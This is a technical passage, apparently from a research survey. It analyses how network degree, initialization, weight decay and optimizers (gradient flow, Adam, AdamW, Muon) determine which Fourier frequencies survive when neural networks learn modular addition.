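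Adding neurons of total norm ε to a KKT network raises the squared norm by ε² and changes the logits by an amount proportional to ε^ν. At degree ν = 2, both scale as ε², so the improvement in the logits can outweigh the increase in squared norm even for a very small neuron. At degree ν = 3, the improvement scales as ε³, which is much smaller than the increase in squared norm when ε is small.

Adding a third factor to each product in the example of Vardi and colleagues makes the degree 3 and shows the difference. The table gives the squared norm when each weight for the second input has size ε and the weights for the first input shrink to keep the output at 1.

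| ε | Two factors (degree 2) | Three factors (degree 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 3.03 |
| 0.4 | 1.68 | 3.22 |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 2.86 |

With two factors, the squared norm falls as soon as ε increases from zero. With three, it first rises, and it drops below its starting value of 3 only when ε exceeds about 0.66. The best solution still uses only the second input, with ε = 0.79 and a squared norm of 1.89. But the starting point is now a local optimum, so no small change from it reduces the norm.

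In the one-hot squared network, the same reasoning proves that a missing frequency cannot enter gradually through new neurons. New neurons of total norm ε raise the margin by at most a constant times ε³. Shrinking the old neurons until the margin returns to its original value lowers their squared norm by an amount also proportional to ε³. The new neurons add ε², so the total squared norm rises when ε is small enough. The argument also holds for a ReLU network with a learned embedding if the new frequency has its own embedding plane and its own neurons. If existing neurons also take on the new frequency, the argument is only heuristic.

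These KKT points are not necessarily local optima, because changes to the existing frequencies may still lower the norm. Suppose two groups of six neurons share a frequency equally. Moving all the strength into one group leaves the logits unchanged and cuts that frequency's squared norm by about 21%, and even a small shift toward one group lowers the norm. Vardi and colleagues prove a similar result for networks of depth 3 or more, where gradient flow can converge to an equal split between two inputs that is not a local optimum. This instability reduces the number of active neurons but does not add a missing frequency.

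At degree 2, in contrast, we can gradually improve any suboptimal network with one hidden layer if it has enough spare neurons. Let θ be the current network and θ′ a network with a smaller norm, both with a margin of at least 1. For 0 < t < 1, we multiply the weights of θ by √(1−t) and add the neurons of θ′ with their weights multiplied by √t. Every lead is then at least (1−t) + t = 1, and the squared norm is (1−t)‖θ‖² + t‖θ′‖², which is less than ‖θ‖². At degree 3, the same mixture guarantees only a lead of (1−t)^(3/2) + t^(3/2), which is less than 1.

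For one-hot ReLU networks, this suggests why every frequency remains. Consider a wide network whose neurons are pure waves with evenly spread phases. Its logits are again sums of cosines, and the strength of each frequency is proportional to the squared norm of its neurons. The L2 margin is therefore proportional to R(K), which is largest for the full set of frequencies. Any network missing some frequencies can then lower its norm by adding a small amount of them. This is not a proof for trained networks, because the ReLU neurons that Morwani and colleagues measured were only about 90% pure. Gradient flow can also add a missing frequency only if it starts with at least a small neuron at that frequency, which a rich initialization provides.

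### How large a missing frequency has to be

Small neurons do grow at degree 3, but slowly. Under gradient flow, the amplitude of a phase-balanced neuron in the squared network grows at a rate proportional to P(k)A², with the predicted probabilities as multipliers. Its relative growth rate is therefore proportional to P(k)A, so larger neurons grow faster in relative terms. A missing frequency q gains on an existing frequency k only if

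P(q)A_q > P(k)A_k.

At degree 2, a frequency's relative growth rate depends on its pull but not on its size, so a frequency with a stronger pull eventually catches up however small it starts.

We can estimate the threshold at degree 3 from R(K). Late in training, nearly all the probability outside the correct answer is on the closest wrong answers. If the frequencies in K have equal strength, the average pull over all frequencies is then 1/R(K) times the average over those in K. A missing frequency with an average pull therefore begins to catch up once its neurons are about R(K) times as large as the existing ones.

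For a single frequency at p = 113, this threshold is only about 0.15%, so although such a network is a KKT point, a very small amount of another frequency is enough to disturb it. For the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, it is about 48%. Once a few well-chosen frequencies are established, a new one must be about half their size before it gains on them.

This estimate is heuristic. It assumes that the new neurons already have the right phases and that the existing frequencies determine the logits. It also treats the five frequencies as equally strong, which they need not be at a KKT point. But it agrees with the experiments of McCracken and colleagues, in which single-frequency networks were rare, even though their networks had a different architecture.

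All of these results depend on how the weights move during training. Jacobs and Montúfar also prove convergence to KKT points for their variants of gradient flow, but the norm in the margin problem changes with the variant. Optimizers such as Adam and Muon also change this norm. Under plain gradient flow at degree 3, which frequencies survive depends on how large each one is when they begin to compete.

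## How initialization and width decide which frequencies survive

Random initial weights contain every frequency in slightly different amounts. At degree 3, larger components grow proportionally faster, so small initial differences can decide which frequencies the trained network uses. We start with a single neuron, where the equations are simplest, and then consider how neurons affect one another.

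### How one frequency takes over a neuron

He et al. derived the early dynamics of a one-hot squared network trained by gradient flow with cross-entropy on the full table. Both inputs share the same weights, so a neuron adds (u_a + u_b)² w_c to the logit of c. At the start, u and w are sums of waves at all frequencies. For a given frequency, let α and φ_u be the amplitude and phase of its wave in u, and β and φ_w those of its wave in w. The phase mismatch D = 2φ_u − φ_w is zero when the phases satisfy the condition from the all-frequencies theorem.

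If the initial weights are small, all the logits are close to zero and every candidate has a probability of about 1/p. A neuron's gradient then hardly depends on what the other neurons compute. On the full table, waves of different frequencies also average out against each other. Each frequency in each neuron therefore follows its own three equations:

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

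The third equation moves D toward zero. While D is more than a quarter turn from zero, cos D is negative and the amplitudes shrink. After that they grow at an increasing rate, because each growth term is a product of two amplitudes.

The equations keep α²β sin D constant, so the phase mismatch D shrinks as the amplitudes α and β grow. If α and β start equal and D starts at a quarter turn, β is only 3.7 times its initial size by the time sin D has fallen to 0.01. The phases therefore settle while the neuron's amplitudes are still too small to affect the output much.

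Solving the equations for four frequencies that all start with α = β = κ shows how much the initial phase matters. In this approximation, the amplitudes become infinite at a finite time, but in a real network the approximation fails shortly before then, when the neuron starts to affect the predictions. The times below are in units of 1/(pκ).

| Initial mismatch D | Time at which the amplitudes run away | Growth of β when the first frequency runs away |
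|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.62 | unlimited |
| 45° | 0.65 | 18 times |
| 90° | 0.75 | 3.9 times |
| 135° | 1.03 | 1.4 times |

A modestly smaller phase mismatch thus leads to a much larger amplitude. He et al. proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate with high probability. This takes time at most on the order of log p/(pκ), up to smaller logarithmic factors, so halving the initial weights roughly doubles the bound. If the initial amplitudes differ, a larger one can make up for a larger phase mismatch.

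ReLU neurons behave similarly, but they also pick up other frequencies. When He and colleagues started each ReLU neuron with a single frequency k, small waves appeared at multiples of k. In their analysis, the gradient toward the r-th multiple falls off as 1/r². For prime p, the multiples of any frequency include all the others, so a missing frequency does not stay at exactly zero in a ReLU network, though it can in a network with squared activations.

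### Early training raises the average margin

He and colleagues also relate this stage to margins. When the logits are near zero, the cross-entropy summed over the table is approximately

p² log p − Σ_(a,b) (correct logit − average of all p logits).

Lowering the loss therefore increases the difference between the correct logit and the average logit. Apart from a factor of (p−1)/p, this difference is the class-weighted margin from the proof of the all-frequencies theorem. The neuron that maximizes this margin has one frequency and matching phases, as do the neurons that early training produces.

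But one frequency is enough to maximize this average. Using every frequency improves only the worst-case margin, which has little influence on the loss until some wrong answers have become more likely than others. Early training therefore explains why each neuron has a single frequency, but it doesn't push neurons toward different frequencies.

### Weight decay as a survival threshold

Wang and colleagues solved similar equations with weight decay. Suppose that without decay, the amplitude of a frequency in some neuron would diverge at time T. With decay of strength λ, it still diverges if T is less than 1/λ, but later, at time −ln(1−λT)/λ. If T is greater than 1/λ, the amplitude shrinks toward zero.

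Weight decay delays the growth of every frequency without changing their order, so if any frequency dominates the neuron, it is the same one that would dominate without decay. If a neuron has matching phases and equal amplitudes x in u, v and w, the amplitudes grow when x > λ/C, where C is the constant in the growth term. Doubling the decay therefore doubles the initial amplitude needed for growth.

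Wang and colleagues tested their equations on a GELU network with 50 neurons, using the full table for p = 7. About half the neurons developed a stable dominant frequency. In 93% of those neurons, the simplified equations had predicted that frequency from the same initial weights.

They also trained networks with 2,000 neurons at p = 113 and four levels of decay. The training set was 80% of the table, and a tenth of its examples had random labels.

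| Decay λ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones, but has 0% test accuracy |
| 0.0001 | Reaches almost 100% on the correct labels, the random labels and the test set |
| 0.0005 | Generalizes well and no longer fits the random labels |
| 0.001 | Fails to converge |

Wang and colleagues note that all the weights can shrink to zero when decay is too strong, as the threshold predicts if no neuron starts above it. The threshold also explains why only a few neurons grew at moderate decay.

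### Independent choices would cover every frequency

Competition within neurons probably doesn't explain, on its own, why a network would end up with only five frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that if each neuron settles on its frequency independently of the others, every frequency is equally likely. Their theorem covers squared networks in the small-logit stage for all commutative groups, including modular addition. In an experiment with modulus 15 and 1,024 neurons, the seven frequencies had nearly equal numbers of neurons.

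At p = 113, if each of m neurons independently picked one of the 56 frequencies with equal probability, they would miss an average of 56 × (55/56)^m frequencies. The same kind of calculation applies to Morwani and colleagues' networks at p = 71.

| Neurons that settle on a frequency | Average number of missing frequencies (of 56) |
|---|---|
| 512 | 0.006 |
| 300 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
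| 5 | 51 |

With 512 neurons, the network would almost certainly have every frequency. Weight decay could reduce the number of frequencies by removing neurons, but it would have to remove all but about five neurons to leave only five frequencies.

The transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 433 neurons that each responded mainly to one of its five key frequencies. If each neuron's frequency had been set independently, the chance that they all fell among the same five would be less than one in 10^400. The neurons' frequencies must therefore have depended on one another.

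### A head start in the shared embedding

A learned embedding links the neurons directly. If frequency k is strong in the embedding, every neuron receives a strong wave at k, and the weights applied to this wave grow faster. Those weights in turn strengthen k in the embedding. An early advantage for one frequency therefore helps it in every neuron, whereas in a one-hot network it helps only in the neuron where it occurs.

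*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examined which frequencies survive in such embeddings. The networks had 128-dimensional embeddings, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a weight decay of 0.5. The paper measured each frequency's signal, the total squared size of its Fourier coefficients across the embedding. All frequencies began with roughly similar signals, but only three to five survived.

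One experiment tested whether a frequency's initial signal affects its survival. Each of ten embeddings was trained 50 times from the same initial values, with new hidden layers and training sets each time. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and the share of runs in which it survived was 0.85.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the signal directly. Ding and colleagues rescaled only one frequency in the initial embedding. That frequency survived in nearly every run when its signal was far above the others, and rarely survived when its signal was far below them.

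Factors other than initial size also affect which frequencies survive. In another experiment, two frequencies started with large signals and all the others with almost none. The larger of the two always survived, and the smaller one survived more often the closer its initial size was to the larger one's. Sometimes a frequency that started near zero also grew back and survived, which Ding and colleagues do not explain.

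Frequencies whose signals grew faster, or shrank more slowly, in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A linear classifier that used both the signal and this early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. This result is hard to interpret. At p = 59, only three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, so always predicting that a frequency will disappear would be correct 83% to 90% of the time. Unless Ding and colleagues balanced the two groups, the classifier adds little over that baseline.

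When Ding and colleagues varied the embedding dimension from 16 to 128, larger embeddings kept more frequencies. They interpret the dimension as a resource for which the frequencies compete. Another possible explanation is that the frequencies start out more nearly equal in a larger embedding. If the initial embedding has independent Gaussian entries, each frequency's signal is a sum over d dimensions, and its relative standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 25% for d = 16 and 9% for d = 128. Among 29 frequencies, the strongest would typically start about 50% above the average in the small embedding and 18% above it in the large one.

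We could test this explanation by giving every frequency the same initial signal and varying d. If the number of surviving frequencies still rose with d, differences in the initial signals could not fully explain the increase.

In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, widening the hidden layer instead tended to reduce the number of frequencies. The effect of width therefore depends on which layer we widen.

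Weight decay also affects which frequencies survive. Ding and colleagues report that without it, all the frequencies survive but the network fails to generalize. A frequency can then remain in the embedding simply because nothing shrinks it, so its survival does not show that the network uses it.

### When a few frequencies leave little loss to reduce

Neurons also interact through the loss. Once some of them give good predictions, the errors shrink, so the other neurons receive smaller gradients. The size of this effect depends on the loss function.

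Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, analyze training with squared error from very small initial weights. They divide the neurons into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. Training then alternates between two steps:

- Each dormant neuron turns toward the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error, and slowly grows until one of them becomes active.
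- The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can, which changes the remaining error for the dormant neurons.

The loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus between them.

Suppose a one-hidden-layer squared network is trained on modular addition, and each residue is represented by a shifted copy of a fixed list of p numbers. The network learns the frequencies in this list from strongest to weakest. In one experiment with p = 20, a network with 18 neurons learned frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, in that order. The estimated time before the network learns a frequency scales with the inverse cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes that time about eight times as long.

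One-hot inputs are a special case in which all the frequencies have equal strength. Their order then depends on the random initial weights.

Under squared error, learning one frequency does not weaken the training signal for the others. The target is a spike at the correct answer, which contains every frequency equally, so each frequency contributes its own equal share of the loss. By Kunin and colleagues' formula, a one-hot network that has learned five of 56 frequencies still has 51/56, or 91%, of its initial loss. Given enough neurons, it should go on to learn the rest. The analysis therefore explains why networks learn frequencies one after another, but it doesn't explain why they never learn most of them.

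With cross-entropy, by contrast, the network only has to make the correct logit much larger than the others. Nanda and colleagues' transformer reached a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ with five key frequencies. Ding and colleagues found that one frequency from a trained network could not solve the task, two left a considerable loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. After the first few frequencies have grown, little error remains to make others grow, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weaker ones.

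This effect is strongest when the first frequencies have a long lead. We can compare degrees using Kunin and colleagues' formula for how long a dormant neuron takes to become active. The times below are for two neurons that already point in equally good directions, one with twice the initial norm of the other. At each degree, the unit of time does not depend on the initial norm.

| Initial norms | Activation times at degree 2 | Activation times at degree 3 |
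|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 3.9 and 4.6 | 49 and 99 |
| 0.0002 and 0.0001 | 8.5 and 9.2 | 4,999 and 9,999 |

At degree 2, the second neuron becomes active soon after the first, and the gap stays the same however small the initial weights are. At degree 3, the second neuron takes about twice as long as the first, and the gap grows in inverse proportion to the initial weights, so the first frequencies have much more time to reduce the loss before the others become active.

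This may be another reason one-hot ReLU networks, which have degree 2, keep their frequencies while networks with an added embedding or hidden layer lose most of them. The formula applies only to networks with one hidden layer, so extending it to the higher-degree networks is our inference. Kunin and colleagues simplify the modular addition case by assuming that all neurons for a frequency become active together, and they have not proved in general that their approximation matches gradient flow.

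He et al. saw this kind of imbalance in squared networks, where training was often unstable. A few neurons with well-matched initial phases grew much faster than the rest and dominated the output, so the others did not develop enough. He et al. suggest either using normalized gradient descent, which removes the effect of the gradient's size, or keeping each neuron's weights at a fixed norm. The modulus-15 experiment above kept the weights at a fixed norm, which may have helped produce its nearly equal counts.

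The imbalance does not always remove frequencies. Morwani and colleagues' squared network kept all 35, but it had a penalty on the L2,3 norm and a learning rate that rose a thousandfold during training, either of which may have helped the slower neurons catch up.

*A Framework on Dynamics of Feature Emergence and Delayed Generalization* (Tian, 2025) also separates independent growth from interaction. As He and colleagues summarize it, the framework has three stages: lazy learning, independent feature learning and interactive feature learning. "Lazy" generally means that the network fits the data while its hidden features barely change. The single-neuron equations describe the independent stage. Frequencies can suppress one another through the loss only once the neurons interact.

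### How many neurons each frequency needs

A frequency is useful only if its neurons cancel one another's unwanted terms. Kunin and colleagues prove that six neurons are enough to remove a frequency's entire share of the squared error, the same number as in the maximum-margin construction. If both inputs share weights, three neurons with phases a third of a turn apart cancel all the unwanted terms except those that peak at 2a and 2b.

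A network can be wide enough for the maximum-margin solution and still miss some frequencies by chance, because random assignment does not divide neurons evenly among frequencies. With 512 neurons and 56 frequencies, the average is about nine neurons per frequency, but about six of the frequencies would have fewer than six. At a width of exactly 3(p−1), or an average of six neurons per frequency, random assignment would leave about e^(−6), or 0.25%, of the frequencies with no neurons. This is less than one frequency at p = 113 but about six at p = 4,999.

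In a wide network, random phases also make the unwanted terms small relative to the wanted ones without exact cancellation, because the wanted terms grow in proportion to the number of neurons and the unwanted ones grow only as its square root. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that a wide enough ReLU network with random matching phases gives the right answer with high probability, even if it has only one frequency.

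The required width depends strongly on the number of frequencies. For a single pair (a, b) at p = 113 with one frequency, their bound on the chance of an error falls below 1 only at about nine billion neurons. Putting the average lead over the closest wrong answer into the same bound gives about 92,000 neurons for the five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues, with the neurons split equally among them, and about 21,000 for all 56. The bound is very loose, so only the comparison is informative. With random phases, going from one frequency to five reduces the required width far more than going from five to 56.

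Trained networks of a few hundred neurons can work with five frequencies partly because training favors phases that cancel the unwanted terms, which lowers the loss, over random phases.

### The scale of the initial weights

All of these accounts assume small initial weights. Kunin and colleagues note that with very large initial weights, training enters the kernel regime, in which a network fits the data while its features hardly change. In that regime, there is no stage in which each neuron settles on one frequency.

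Smaller initial weights slow early growth under gradient flow. At degree 3, they also extend the lead of the frequencies that grow first and, with weight decay, leave fewer neurons above the size needed to survive. Degree 2 has no such size threshold because growth and decay are both proportional to a neuron's norm. Whether a neuron grows therefore depends on its direction and the strength of the decay.

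Wang and colleagues varied the standard deviation of the initial weights in their 2,000-neuron networks from about 0.47 down to 0.0005. With suitable decay, the networks with smaller initial weights converged sooner. The slow early growth in the theory is derived for gradient flow on a full table of correct labels. Wang and colleagues used Adam, which compensates for small gradients, and trained on part of the table with some random labels, so their result does not test how long the early stage lasts under gradient flow.

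Convergence time also does not determine how many frequencies a network keeps. To test whether initialization scale affects that number, we could train one-hot networks of degrees 2 and 3 with plain gradient descent, varying only the size of the initial weights within each degree. If the lead of the first frequencies matters, shrinking the initial weights should reduce the number of frequencies kept more at degree 3 than at degree 2.

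## What Adam, AdamW and Muon favor

Most of the convergence theorems above describe gradient flow, but most of the experiments used Adam or AdamW. The choice of optimizer changes the norm in the margin problem and may also change the number of frequencies that training favors.

### How each optimizer builds its step

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 0.01, the first moves 300 times as far. The gradient descent step lowers the loss more than any other step of the same small L2 length.

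Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. It changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. If a gradient stays steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the two weights in the example move equally far. Such a step lowers the loss the most when we limit the largest change in any single weight. The corresponding norm of a network is the L∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value among its weights.

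AdamW adds weight decay by also subtracting ηλ times the weight at each step. Adam with an L2 penalty instead adds λ times the weight to the gradient before computing the averages.

Muon works on whole weight matrices. It averages each matrix's gradient over recent steps, then uses a short approximate procedure called Newton-Schulz iteration to set all the average's nonzero singular values to 1. The corresponding norm is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. Muon usually trains only the hidden matrices, while AdamW trains the embedding and output weights.

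### What the theorems guarantee

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study training without weight decay. If the direction of the weights converges, they prove that it converges to a KKT point of the margin problem with the optimizer's own norm. This is the L∞ norm for Adam, and for Muon it is the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix. The theorem assumes that:

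- the task has two classes and the loss has an exponential tail;
- the network is homogeneous and its outputs are smooth functions of the weights;
- the limiting direction has a positive margin;
- the learning rate falls fast enough (faster than t^(−2/3) at degree 3), but slowly enough that its total over time is infinite;
- for Adam, ε is zero and v averages over at least as long a period as m.

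The one-hot squared network is smooth and homogeneous, so it fits the theorem well apart from having p classes. The theorem covers ReLU networks only if, for every example, each neuron eventually stays active or stays inactive. This condition seemed to fail when Gronich and Vardi trained ReLU networks to separate odd from even handwritten digits. Even so, Adam reached a larger L∞ margin than Muon or normalized gradient descent, and Muon reached the largest spectral margin.

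AdamW needs a different theorem because of its weight decay. In *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, Xie and Li (2024) prove that if AdamW converges, it converges to a KKT point of the problem of minimizing the training loss with every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. They assume full-batch training, a continuously differentiable loss, and learning rates that never increase and sum to infinity. As in the previous theorem, v must average over at least as long a period as m.

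Decay in AdamW caps the size of each weight at 1/λ. When a weight has stopped moving and its gradient is not zero, Adam's part of the step has size 1 and must cancel λ times the weight, so the weight is exactly 1/λ or −1/λ. With an L2 penalty instead, Adam, like gradient descent, can stop only where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero. The L2 comparison of frequency sets therefore still applies to the networks of McCracken and colleagues, if those networks converged.

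The theorem of Jacobs and Montúfar covers a family of norms between these cases. They study mirror flow, in which the gradient updates transformed weights. One version of this flow, hyperbolic entropy, moves a weight θ at √(θ² + λ) times its gradient, where λ is a constant. Large weights move faster, so magnitude concentrates in a few of them, and the limiting norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Another version divides the gradient by 2|θ| + λ, which slows large weights and makes the L3 norm the limiting norm.

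For homogeneous networks, including ReLU networks, trained on two classes with an exponential loss, they prove that once the loss has fallen below 1, the weights converge in direction to a KKT point for the limiting norm. Adam is not one of these flows, but their norms approach the L∞ norm as the exponent grows, at the dense end of the range. The approach to the limiting norm can be exponentially slow, so training may stop long before that norm describes the network.

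### Which frequencies a cap on each weight favors

The following calculations use the one-hot squared network and the full table. They are not published results.

Under the L∞ norm, copying every neuron doubles the logits without changing the largest weight, so a maximum-margin network uses its whole width. Suppose we divide a fixed number of neurons equally among the frequencies in K, with cosine weights of amplitude 1 and phases that cancel the unwanted terms. The total strength is then the same for every K, and the relative margin is R(K). The five key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer give 0.48 times the full set's margin, the same ratio as under the theorem's L2,3 norm.

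The spectral norm favors the full set even more strongly. Neurons with different frequencies act on perpendicular directions, so adding a frequency with its own neurons does not raise the largest singular value, and the strengths of the frequencies add up. With six neurons per frequency, the full set has about 23 times the margin of the five frequencies.

| Norm | Optimizer it corresponds to | Margin of the five frequencies relative to all 56 |
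|---|---|---|
| L2 | gradient descent | 1.6 |
| L2,3 | none of these | 0.48 |
| L∞ | Adam | 0.48 |
| Spectral | Muon | 0.04 |

Pure cosines are not the best weights under the L∞ norm. A neuron's average class-weighted margin over the table is linear in each weight when the others are held fixed. We can therefore move each weight in turn to one end of its allowed range without lowering the average, so some best neuron has only the weights 1 and −1. Replacing each cosine by its sign gives a square wave, which doubles the average at p = 113. A square wave of frequency k also contains the frequencies 3k, 5k and so on, which hold about 19% of its power.

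The maximum-margin network still has to contain every frequency if it is wide enough. We can add copies of a best neuron with the residues shifted and multiplied in every possible way. The logits for all wrong answers are then equal, and the argument from the all-frequencies theorem applies. This construction needs p²(p−1) neurons, or about 1.4 million at p = 113, so it does not determine the exact optimum for networks of ordinary width.

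*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a reason to care about the L∞ norm that doesn't depend on the optimizer. It bounds the test error of a one-hot squared network with h neurons, margin γ on its n training examples and no weight larger than r in absolute value. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is √(p/n) · (h²r³/γ)^(1/3). Because the margin enters through a cube root, going from all 56 frequencies to the five would raise the bound by only 28% at a fixed width. By this measure, keeping the other 51 frequencies does little for generalization.

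### Why AdamW transformers can still be sparse

This does not necessarily conflict with the transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with AdamW, which use only three to five frequencies. Those networks have a learned embedding, and its coordinates are still a limited resource under the cap.

Suppose each of the D coordinates of the embedding carries one frequency. With |K| frequencies, a neuron can use only D/|K| coordinates for its own frequency, so its input shrinks as |K| grows. For a ReLU network with a fixed number of neurons, the L∞ margin is then proportional to R(K)/|K|, which gives the five key frequencies about 5.4 times the margin of the full set. Mixing several frequencies in one coordinate would reduce this advantage.

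The first hidden layer of a deeper one-hot network is a shared resource of the same kind. So the L∞ norm, like the L2 norm, can favor using all the frequencies in a one-hot network with one hidden layer, but only a few in a network with an additional layer of weights.

Neither theorem covers these transformers. ReLU is not smooth, ordinary attention is not homogeneous, and the weights may not have converged when training stopped. The result for Adam also assumes no weight decay and a decreasing learning rate. Xie and Li's result allows weight decay but omits ε.

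Nanda and colleagues' network also does not appear to have most of its weights at a cap. The five key frequencies alone account almost exactly for each neuron's effect on the logits, whereas square waves would normally add other frequencies. This evidence is indirect because that effect depends on the product of two weight matrices.

The constant ε may explain why. As the loss approaches zero, the gradients can become so small that ε dominates the denominator. AdamW's step is then approximately

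−(η/ε)(g + ελw),

where g is the gradient of weight w. This is gradient descent on the loss plus an L2 penalty of ελ/2 times the squared weights. An optimizer that starts out under one norm can therefore end up under another. Gronich and Vardi note that an earlier analysis, which kept ε but left out momentum, found a bias toward the L2 margin for this reason. They set ε to zero because they consider it negligible in practice.

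In long modular-addition runs, ε is not always negligible. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained a transformer based on Nanda and colleagues' design, with 4,096 neurons and p = 31. After about 20,000 steps, √v for the weights into these neurons had fallen below 10⁻⁸, and it ended between 10⁻¹¹ and 5 × 10⁻¹¹. They report √v only for this wide network, so we don't know whether ε also dominated in the original transformer.

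The same experiments show that a network can use many neurons without using many frequencies. Sager and colleagues measure how evenly a layer's neurons share its outgoing weights, using a participation ratio that equals 1 when every neuron's outgoing weights have the same norm. In their version of the original transformer at p = 113, the ratio was 0.955. Nanda and colleagues' transformer likewise had hundreds of active neurons, but these were tuned to only five frequencies.

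### Changing the learning rule

Sager and colleagues also tested directly whether changing how a network is trained changes how many frequencies it depends on. Their main network takes a and b as one-hot vectors and has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. It learns addition modulo p = 31, which has 15 frequencies, from 60% of the addition table. The baseline optimizer is Adam with an L2 penalty of 10⁻³.

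The modified rule, called credit equalization, rescales each first-layer neuron's gradient to the layer's average size, without changing its direction, before passing it to Adam. This raised the effective number of neurons from about 154 to 254 of 256 and lowered test accuracy from 99.8% to 97.6%.

To measure how the networks use frequencies, they ranked the frequencies by total power in the first-layer weights, then either kept only the strongest ones or removed them, without retraining. The table gives the average test accuracy over five seeds.

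| Test | Rule | 4 frequencies | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the strongest | reference | 57% | 86% | 97% | 100% |
| Keep only the strongest | equalized | 42% | 69% | 86% | 93% |
| Remove the strongest | reference | 44% | 19% | 6% | 2% |
| Remove the strongest | equalized | 73% | 46% | 23% | 10% |

The equalized network needs more frequencies to reach a given accuracy and loses less accuracy when its strongest ones are removed. It still relies on some frequencies more than others. Keeping six random frequencies gave 43% accuracy, compared with 69% for the six strongest. Removing four random frequencies left 87%, compared with 73% when the four strongest were removed.

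Both rules use the same optimizer, data and initial weights, so the difference comes from the rescaling. Adam's step size depends little on the overall size of the gradient, and the L2 penalty adds a decay term to that gradient. Further controls suggest that when a neuron's own gradient is small, the decay term dominates, and Adam turns it into a full-sized step that shrinks the neuron.

Rescaling only each neuron's decay term gave a participation of 0.993, the same as full equalization. Rescaling the gradient and the decay together gave 0.574, close to the reference value of 0.606. These controls measured neurons rather than frequencies, so the link between decay and the number of frequencies is less certain.

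In a simple model by Sager and colleagues, equal steps can also weaken the head start of larger components. Each unit contributes the product of two equal weights, and training fits the sum of the contributions to 1. If one unit's weights start at 0.02 and another's at 0.01, gradient flow preserves their ratio, so the final contributions are 0.8 and 0.2. With equal steps, the difference stays at 0.01 and the contributions become 0.507 and 0.493. Adam without decay would behave similarly as long as its steps are close to 1 or −1. The gradient-flow argument that early frequencies keep a long lead at degree 3 therefore may not hold for Adam.

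Decoupled decay also keeps more neurons in use, as expected if it caps individual weights. In the same two-layer network, AdamW gave a participation of 0.91, compared with about 0.60 for Adam with an L2 penalty. But the AdamW run needed a much larger decay coefficient to generalize. Both networks could also be pruned to 70 to 77 neurons and keep 95% accuracy.

### Few comparisons count frequencies

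Comparisons of frequency use across optimizers are rare. Sager and colleagues trained their network with eight alternatives to Adam, but they compared how the computation was distributed across neurons, not frequency use. Participation was between 0.47 and 0.61 for seven of the optimizers, including Muon. It was 0.986 for Nero, which normalizes each neuron's gradient separately and ran without weight decay. The Muon run added an L2 penalty to the gradient, so it does not test what the spectral norm alone favors.

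The closest thing to a frequency comparison is in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained one-layer transformers at p = 97 on 40% of the addition table. A concentration score for the embedding's Fourier spectrum was 0.085 with AdamW and 0.022 with Muon. If this is the usual score, the sum of the squares of each frequency's share of the power, its inverse is an effective number of frequencies, about 12 for AdamW and 45 for Muon, out of 48.

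The direction agrees with the calculation for the spectral norm, even though AdamW trained the embedding in both cases and Muon trained only the hidden matrices. But a frequency in the embedding may not affect the output. Wang calls the score a coarse proxy and did not delete frequencies to see which ones mattered.

A random embedding also has a nearly uniform spectrum, so Wang checked how far each embedding had moved from its initial value. The change was about 99% of the initial norm under both optimizers, which Wang takes as evidence that Muon found a different solution. But an embedding that had only shrunk to 1% of its initial size would show the same change and keep the nearly uniform spectrum of a random embedding.

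Other studies compare how quickly networks generalize. In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025), networks took an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports medians of 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW, but test accuracy later fell in every Muon configuration it tested. Wang saw similar collapses in six of eight runs when Muon used one Newton-Schulz iteration instead of five. With one iteration, the concentration score was 0.069, most of the way from Muon's usual value to AdamW's. A count from a single checkpoint may therefore depend on when training stopped as well as on the optimizer.

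## Training time, decay strength and the training split

The maximum-margin theorems describe a limit in which training never ends or weight decay shrinks to zero. The all-frequencies theorem also assumes that the network trains on the whole addition table. Real runs stop while the logits are still fairly small, and many use only part of the table.

### Slow growth without weight decay

For a network of degree ν trained without decay, Lyu and Li prove that after time t the loss is of order

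1 / (t (log t)^(2−2/ν)),

while the weight norm grows as (log t)^(1/ν). At degree 3, doubling the norm therefore means multiplying log t by eight, for example going from 10⁴ to 10³² units of time. The logits grow in proportion to the norm to the power ν, and so to log t. Each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 2.3 to the correct answer's lead over the wrong ones.

Unlike the margin, which depends only on the smallest lead, cross-entropy depends on all of them. Suppose the closest wrong answer trails the correct one by 9 and another trails by 10% more. The second wrong answer still contributes 41% as much to the loss as the closest one (e^(−0.9)). If the smallest lead were 100, the same 10% difference would reduce that figure to 0.005%. The leads must therefore be very large before training acts on the smallest one alone.

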